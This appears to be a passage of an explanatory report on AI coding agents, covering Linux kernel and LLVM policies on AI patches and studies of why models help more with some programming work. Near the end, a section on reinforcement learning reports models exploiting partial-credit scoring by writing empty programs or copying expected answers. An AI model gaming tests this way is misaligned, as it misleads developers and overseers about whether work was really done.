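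Opinions in November differed sharply. Torvalds was encouraged by the many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that safely runs small programs supplied by users. This helps maintainers, who have to repair the bug themselves when a report comes without a fix. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) adds that Torvalds thought the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked.

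That same week, Lorenzo Stoakes stepped back from reviewing memory-management code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes his complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much".

Both accounts can be accurate. Torvalds mostly receives patches that a maintainer has already accepted, while a reviewer like Stoakes also has to read those that should be rejected. Memory management may also be harder for AI than other areas. Neither account includes the number of hours reviewers spent or saved.

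### The cost of a plausible mistake

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, said AI-generated patches had suddenly improved from obvious garbage to about two-thirds correct. AI Beat's *Something Happened a Month Ago* reports this secondhand from a conference talk, and the figure is his rough estimate.

Even at that rate, the wrong patches can take up most of a reviewer's time. Suppose 90 patches arrive and 60 are correct. If a correct patch takes 20 minutes to review and a wrong one takes an hour to disprove, the correct ones take 20 hours and the wrong ones take 30, so a third of the patches use 60% of the time. Obviously wrong patches would take less time, because a reviewer can reject one in a minute.

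AI reviewers create the same problem. Sashiko, a review program from Google's kernel team, now checks patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. AI Beat reports that it caught 53% of a set of bugs that had already passed human review. If that's right, it catches many bugs that people miss, but the figure doesn't include false alarms.

In the conference talk *Citation Needed*, Google developer Tabba (2026) explains how those false alarms arise. In difficult parts of the kernel, Sashiko sometimes invents a detail of how a processor works, then confidently reports code that conflicts with it as a bug. The maintainer has to check the processor's specification to refute the report. Tabba argues that such a false report is worse than a missed bug. That seems too strong for a serious security flaw, but it may well be true of the many bugs that have little effect on anyone.

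### Rules that projects have adopted

After a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, Linux adopted written rules that made a person responsible for each patch. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that under these rules, contributors should also mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag.

The tag lasted less than a year. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM", because the name gave companies free advertising and reviewers little information. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The maintainers dropped the requirement in October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Torvalds called a ban on AI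 "utterly stupid" and said he simply expects contributors to understand what they are doing.

The Linux kernel's current rules, in *AI Coding Assistants*, focus on evidence. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to write a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, unless the bug is trivial. It must also write a fix, since an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. The assistant then builds and tests the fix, and states plainly anything it could not test. It may never send the result itself, and a person has to review and sign the code.

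Requiring a reproducer moves the work of disproving a false report from the maintainer to the sender. In the example with 90 patches, most of the 30 wrong ones would never arrive if their senders had to trigger the bug first. The requirement is less useful for a new feature, because no single failing program can show that an agent has found all the files it needed to change.

The compiler framework LLVM adopted a policy on AI tools in January 2026. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions (#154441)* explains that the project had received a growing number of AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read all generated code before requesting review and be able to answer questions about it. Unlike Linux, LLVM still asks them to label substantial AI-generated content. It bans agents that post without a person's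 approval, except for one program that maintains build files.

The policy's basic test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. LLVM's example of a good contribution is a change that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. A reviewer can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote the code, as they can with a reproducer in a bug report.

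LLVM also forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue". These tasks are rarely urgent, and they exist to teach newcomers how the code fits together. An agent could finish many of them quickly, but the project would then train fewer people who might later notice that a change has missed a file.

Other projects have gone further. DevClass reported in January that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had stopped paying bug bounties for reports of security flaws after low-quality AI submissions put pressure on its maintainers. It also reported that Fedora, Gentoo, Rust and QEMU had proposed or adopted AI policies, most of them stricter than LLVM's.

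### An expert's own patch

In October 2026 Torvalds used Claude Code on an old performance problem in the kernel. When many processor cores read the same file at once, they slow one another down by competing for the same data in their caches. Several developers had tried to fix this over the years, but none had found a solution that worked well in every case.

Slashdot, quoting several news reports, says that Claude wrote the code, the tests and a first version of the documentation under Torvalds's direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks. In a test designed to provoke the problem, the new code ran 23 times as fast as the old, though Torvalds warned that no real workload would gain that much.

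Torvalds then sent the work as a series of ten patches to other developers, who found a race condition and raised concerns about how the code reclaims memory. He handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

The agent helped someone who knows the kernel extremely well produce a fast prototype for a problem that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The prototype was not a finished change, and Torvalds, Claude's review and the tests all missed the race condition. Torvalds may have saved many hours, but the reviewers and Shutsemau took on some of the remaining work, and no one has reported how long any of them spent.

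## Why models help more with some programming work than with other work

Agents have ported half a million lines of systems code in under two weeks, but have also built web shops that sell the same item twice. The old view that web work is easy and systems work is hard doesn't explain both results. Programmers and researchers have offered four testable explanations for where models help.

### Four explanations

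One explanation is that models learn from public code, which contains far more of some languages and libraries than of others. In *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, Brodsky quotes Alex Gu, a researcher at MIT, who says that rare languages and libraries force a model to extrapolate, which is "often harder than reiterating code similar to the training distribution". If this is right, a model should do worse on the same problem, with the same tests, in a rarer language.

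Another possible explanation is that some work is easier to check. When a task has a quick and reliable way to tell whether the code is correct, an agent can find and fix its own mistakes, and AI companies can use the task to train models. If this explanation is right, adding such a check should improve results even when the task and language stay the same, and low-level work with good tests should go better than web work without them.

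A third explanation is that some work depends on knowledge nobody has written down. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) quotes Gu as saying that "every company's code base is kind of different and unique". A model that doesn't know a company's conventions may call functions that don't exist or break internal rules. If this explanation is right, writing the knowledge down should help a lot, and an old web application should cause models as much trouble as an old database.

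The last reason is that mistakes do more harm in some work than in other work. BlueOptima, which sells software for measuring developers' work, argues in *AI Coding Performance Depends on Your Tech Stack* that models do well where problems are local, the patterns are common and "the cost of a mistake is low". If two tasks differ only in how much harm a mistake would do, people should save less time on the riskier one, because they will check the code more carefully.

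The filtered invoice list is common, easy to test, easy to explain and easy to repair. All four explanations predict that a model will help with it, so a model's success with it can't show which explanation is right.

### The same problems in common and rare languages

In The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, JavaScript makes up 17% of the code, C++ 5.4%, Python 3.6% and Fortran 0.07% (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi et al., 2025, *Agnostics*). Commercial models may learn from a different mix. But if the shares are similar, the amount of code in each language can't explain much of a gap between web and systems work, because C++ is more common than Python. Models could still do worse on kinds of code that are rare within a language, such as lock-free code in public C++.

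In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Fei Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do better in popular languages. They gave five models one attempt at each of 3,011 programming puzzles in eight languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% in Python, 78.8% in C++ and 71.2% in Rust, but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. It did almost as well in the two systems languages, C++ and Rust, as in Python, and much worse in languages that few programmers use. This fits the 2025 Stanford estimates, in which AI brought little or no gain in COBOL and Haskell.

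The models in this test could not run their code. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95% of the failures in Erlang were compiler errors, which an agent can often fix by reading the message and trying again, so the results probably overstate how much a rare language would hold back an agent.

The same study compared web frameworks. AI coding tools built 17 ordinary applications, such as a library system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenters' only help was to paste error messages back into the tool. With React and Express, or with Django, the tools completed most of the applications, often within three attempts. With SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

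Web work can be hard for a model too if the framework is unpopular, but popularity is difficult to measure. Models also did badly when using Svelte with FastAPI, although each has about as many GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) as Django. Django is older and has many more questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, so the amount of public material that has built up about a framework may matter more than its current popularity.

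When a capable agent has good tests, its success rate drops much less in a rare language. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave agents 100 contest problems in four languages and let them run all the tests. GPT-5.5 found a passing solution to 100% of the problems in Python, 99% in Java, 98% in Rust and 97% in OCaml, the rare language. However, it produced 1.30 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python on the same problem.

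Rarity may not explain the extra token use either. GPT-5.5 also used 1.30 times as many tokens in Java, which has about as much public code as Python. The results for Gemma 4, a much smaller model, fit the familiarity explanation better. It solved 84% of the problems in Python and 62% in OCaml, and 92% of its failed OCaml versions did not compile. It sometimes repeated a failed program unchanged.

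### Languages that almost nobody uses

Brainfuck is a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. GitHub has about 340 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short problems in Brainfuck and four other deliberately awkward languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In the unusual languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even when it could see the errors and revise its program up to five times.

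A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested full coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could keep files and run their programs without limit. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems overall, whereas before it had solved at most 11.2% in any of these languages.

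The strongest agents partly avoided the unfamiliar language by writing Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, which let them use named variables and reusable functions. When the researchers banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. Familiarity therefore still mattered, but an agent with tools could use a familiar language to produce code in an unfamiliar one.

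Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools. Running the interpreter, the program that executes the code, more times helped Claude Opus 4.6 but left Haiku 4.5 near zero. Checking code is useful only to an agent that can work out what to change after a failure. In Brainfuck, a written description of the Python method didn't help Sonnet 4.6, but ready-made helper code raised its score from 12 problems to 64.

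These languages are hard for people too, so the experiments can't separate rarity from difficulty. *DatalogBench* (2026) uses Datalog, a rare but practical language for querying data with logical rules. Running the models as agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 53.2% to 83.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 64.2% to 86.8%. The agents could test their programs on one example, but a program can fit that example and fail on other data.

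### Languages that are new to the developer

Developers may need a model's help more when a language is new to them but familiar to the model. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub users around their first visible use of Claude Code. In that month, the number of languages in which they changed code rose by 2.5, from an earlier average of 0.9. About 1.2 of that month's languages did not appear in their earlier observed records.

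The increase shrank to 1.2 languages after one month and 0.7 after two. About two-thirds of the initial increase remained when the researchers removed every change that listed Claude as a co-author, though developers can delete that label.

This association may not be causal, because someone who has just decided to write a Rust program may install Claude Code for that reason and would have started using Rust that month anyway. Quispe and Xu also don't say which new languages developers try first, so the results can't show whether agents bring more people into systems programming. The results do suggest that many developers now use agents for work outside their usual languages.

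### Four ways to write the same parallel code

*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to systems programming. It concerns task runtimes, libraries that split a calculation into tasks, track which tasks must wait for others, and spread them across processor cores. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote the same seven numerical kernels in C++ for four runtimes. Of these, OpenMP has plenty of public example code, while TTG, the youngest, has very little.

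The agents could compile their code and compare its output with a small sample. The researchers then tested it on larger inputs with 1 to 64 threads. The two weakest models almost never succeeded. The other three produced these results:

| Runtime | Correct and parallel, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| OpenMP | 17 |
| HPX | 17 |
| StarPU | 16 |
| TTG | 11 |

Bantel and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that success depends more on how familiar the runtime is than on how difficult the algorithm is. The same three models got all 12 parallel versions of the simplest vector operation right, but only 4 of 12 for Cholesky factorisation, a way of splitting a matrix in which many steps depend on earlier ones. That difference is larger than the one between OpenMP and the less familiar TTG. TTG may also be harder to use, because programmers must describe a calculation as a graph. Even so,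 the fastest Cholesky kernel the models wrote used TTG, and it ran faster than the standard library the researchers used for comparison.

Results with HPX are some evidence that testing can make up for unfamiliarity. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, models had one attempt, and their HPX code often called functions that were out of date or did not exist. In the later study, models could use a compiler to correct their code, and the three better models did as well with HPX as with OpenMP.

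Of the 108 kernels that an agent had compiled at least once, 90 were correct, compared with 5 of the 67 that no agent had compiled. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models do better when they can check their work, because the two weakest models wrote or abandoned most of the uncompiled kernels and might have failed anyway.

Errors that the sample output could not reveal are better evidence. Seven of one model's "parallel" kernels gave correct answers but did no work in parallel. The agents had tested whether the answers were right but rarely measured whether more cores made the program faster.

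### Karpathy's remarks on nanochat

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot from scratch. Slashdot's *OpenAI Cofounder Builds New Open Source LLM 'Nanochat'* reports that it had about 8,000 lines and that Karpathy wrote nearly all of it by hand. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". In the full remark, quoted on Hacker News, he said the code was possibly "too far off the data distribution". In an interview that month, transcribed in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he similarly said that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before".

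Many people cited these remarks, one expert's impression of the agents of 2025, as evidence for the familiarity explanation. Karpathy's view soon changed. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), by February 2026 he still found that agents failed when he asked them simply to make nanochat better, but he called them "still incredibly net useful" for well-defined tasks under supervision. He had tried twice to have them run experiments automatically, without success, and was planning a third attempt.

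Karpathy then built autoresearch, which Willison describes as a coding agent running hundreds of semi-autonomous experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. So agents became useful on a project that had seemed too unusual for them. This is consistent with the idea that models help more when results can be checked, because the agent can compare each experiment's result with the last. But the models had also improved, and nanochat had been public for months, so newer models may have seen its code.

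### How training favours work with automatic scores

How easily work can be checked can also affect what a model learns during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a training program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. For code, the program can run tests and use the share that pass as the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that test scores are more consistent than people's opinions, because the same code gets the same score each time. A computer can also score far more attempts than people could.

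Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used a stricter score, *R*, of 1 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the training program compared each score with the others:

advantage = (*R* − average *R* in the group) / standard deviation of *R* in the group

If 8 of the 32 programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. If all 32 fail, no program is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model can therefore improve only at work it already sometimes gets right, although an initial success rate of 0.09% was enough in one case.

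This method greatly improved small models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Adding each language took only a few lines of settings to compile and run its code. All the training problems had one right answer that a program could print as text. For problems like these, an oracle can partly make up for a shortage of public code. But the method couldn't score whether accounts staff find a page easy to use, and it would give a misleading score to a database change that fails once in a million runs.

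Training on automatic scores can also teach a model to score well without solving the problem. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving partial credit to programs that merely ran, or that passed only the tests the model could see, models were very likely to exploit it by writing empty programs or copying the expected answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that a model can't fool a well-written test suite, but these results show how much that depends on the quality of the tests and scoring.

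According to *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026), most of this training rewards only correctness. The paper's method also gives correct programs a higher score the closer they come to an expert's speed. Low-level optimisation suits this kind of training well because a timer can provide the score. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) applied execution-based training to C++. Its best model solved 61.5% of 26 tasks within two rounds of testing, but six of those tasks had also been used to train it, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it handles new tasks.

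Reinforcement learning is probably one reason models do well on tasks with tests, in both web and systems work. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much it contributes, because that would require knowing which tasks the models were trained on.

### Does checkability explain the exceptions?

Most of the best systems results of 2026 came from projects with a reliable way to check the code. The new C compiler could be compared with GCC, Bun's port could be tested with more than a million checks, and the GPU kernels could be timed and compared with a reference program. In web applications, agents got a calendar's layout and users' permissions wrong when no test covered them. Lack of familiarity doesn't explain these failures, since calendars and permission checks are very common in public code.

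But in many of these cases, an agent could easily have written the missing test. A test that sends two orders for the last item in a shop takes a few lines of code, yet most of the agents' code oversold the item. So whether a task can be checked matters less than whether someone sets up the check. This fits Luu's claim that models can build more than they can verify without guidance.

A reliable way to check a model's work was not always enough to get good code. The C compiler from early 2026 produced slow code, even though the speed of a compiled program is easy to measure. When agents later replaced the back end of Triton's compiler, GPT-6 Astra matched the original's speed on matrix multiplication and GPT-5.4 did not, although both had the same kind of tests and timing. The difference came from how well each model could use the measurements.

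### Unwritten knowledge and costly mistakes

If unwritten knowledge is the obstacle, old web code should be hard for models too. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found a smaller gain in one company's older repositories. LoLBench tested the idea more directly. Agents solved many more tasks when they also got a file tree and interface descriptions, though this material included design decisions.

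Agents can now search a codebase for much of what they need. Armando Solar-Lezama, who led the research MIT described, warned in 2025 that search tools often miss code that does the same job but looks different. Better search could fix that, but it can't find a rule that nobody has written down, such as whether a partly paid invoice counts as unpaid.

People spend longer checking code when mistakes would do more harm, so an agent can save a smaller share of the total time even if its code is equally good. Suppose a change to an invoice page takes eight hours to write by hand and one to check. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from nine hours to two, a saving of 78%. A change to a database's locking code might also take eight hours to write, but 16 to check. The agent would then cut the total from 24 hours to 17, a saving of 29%. If the reviewers trust the agent less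 than a colleague and check for 24 hours, the job takes 25 hours, one hour longer than without the agent.

BlueOptima reports that models succeeded at about 32% of refactoring tasks in JavaScript and 3% to 4% in C. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. These figures measure only whether a change is right, not how much damage an error would cause. They also come from single attempts without an agent. Other studies rank the languages differently, so the choice of tasks probably matters more than the language. Models did about as well in C++ as in Python on Gu and colleagues' puzzles, and LoLBench's C and C++ projects had the highest share of passed tests.

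Mistakes in web code can also do serious harm, such as leaking customers' invoices. The harm from a mistake therefore varies widely within web work, as it does within systems programming, where a slow prototype compiler may do no harm.

### Where the explanations disagree

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence for each kind of work, not measurements.

| Work | Familiar to models? | Quick, reliable oracle? | Knowledge written down? | Mistakes cheap? | Do the predictions differ? |
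|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web application on a common framework | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No, all predict much help |
| Permissions in a web application | Yes | Only after someone states the policy | Often not | No | Yes, only familiarity predicts much help |
| Change to an old web application | The language is, the codebase isn't | Partly | Often not | Often | Yes, cheap mistakes predict more help than unwritten knowledge does |
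| New compiler or decoder for a public standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in real use | Yes, only the cost of mistakes predicts little help |
| Port of a well-tested program | Partly | Yes | Mostly, in the old code | No | Yes, only the cost of mistakes clearly predicts little help |
| GPU kernel | Less than web code | Yes, with sound tests and timing | Mostly | Depends on its use | Yes, checkability predicts more help than familiarity |
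| Large feature in a database or compiler | The language is, the design isn't | Mainly for old behaviour | Often not | No | Slightly, only familiarity with the language predicts help |
| New lock-free data structure | Less than web code | No | Partly | No | No, all predict less help |

Agents often got permissions wrong despite the many examples in public code, which is evidence against the familiarity explanation. Sumner and Toub both reported very large savings when porting programs that many people rely on, probably because strong tests made errors easier to find. Their results are evidence against the explanation that models help less where mistakes do more harm. Ease of checking fits both results better, but these comparisons are between different projects, which also differed in their models, budgets and engineers.

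Someone who works only on lock-free code and simple web applications would see a large gap between systems and web work, but couldn't tell which of the four causes explains it.

### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could measure separately how much it helps a model to know the language well and to be able to check its output. They could have agents write the same program, such as a decompressor, in a common language like C++ and a rare one like OCaml. In each language, half the agents would get only the specification and a compiler, and the other half would also get a trusted program to compare outputs with. Hidden tests would score all of them.

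Suppose that without the trusted program, agents solve the task in 90% of runs in C++ and 60% in OCaml. If the program raises those rates to 95% and 93%, it removes nearly all of OCaml's disadvantage. If it raises them to only 95% and 65%, it helps a little in both languages, and the model's familiarity with the language matters as much as before. Existing studies cover parts of this design, but they use different models and problems, so nobody can combine their results into a clean comparison.

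OCaml may also be harder or easier than C++ for some tasks. A researcher could avoid this problem by inventing a dialect of Python with different keywords and punctuation. The dialect would be new to the model but otherwise no harder than Python, so a lower score would have to come from unfamiliarity.

Testing the effect of unwritten knowledge would require a codebase whose maintainers can answer questions. Before the experiment, they could write down facts about the existing code, such as which distant file lists the operators that may skip evaluating their right side. Only some agents would get these facts, and none would get a design for the new feature, whereas agents in LoLBench's experiment did get one.

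To test whether the harm a mistake could do affects how much time a model saves, the researchers could study reviewers without running the agent. They would give two groups of engineers the same patch and test results, tell one group that the patch is for an internal report and the other that it is for a payment system, and record how long each group takes to approve or reject it. If the payment system group takes much longer, the greater potential harm reduces the time saved even when the model's work is identical.
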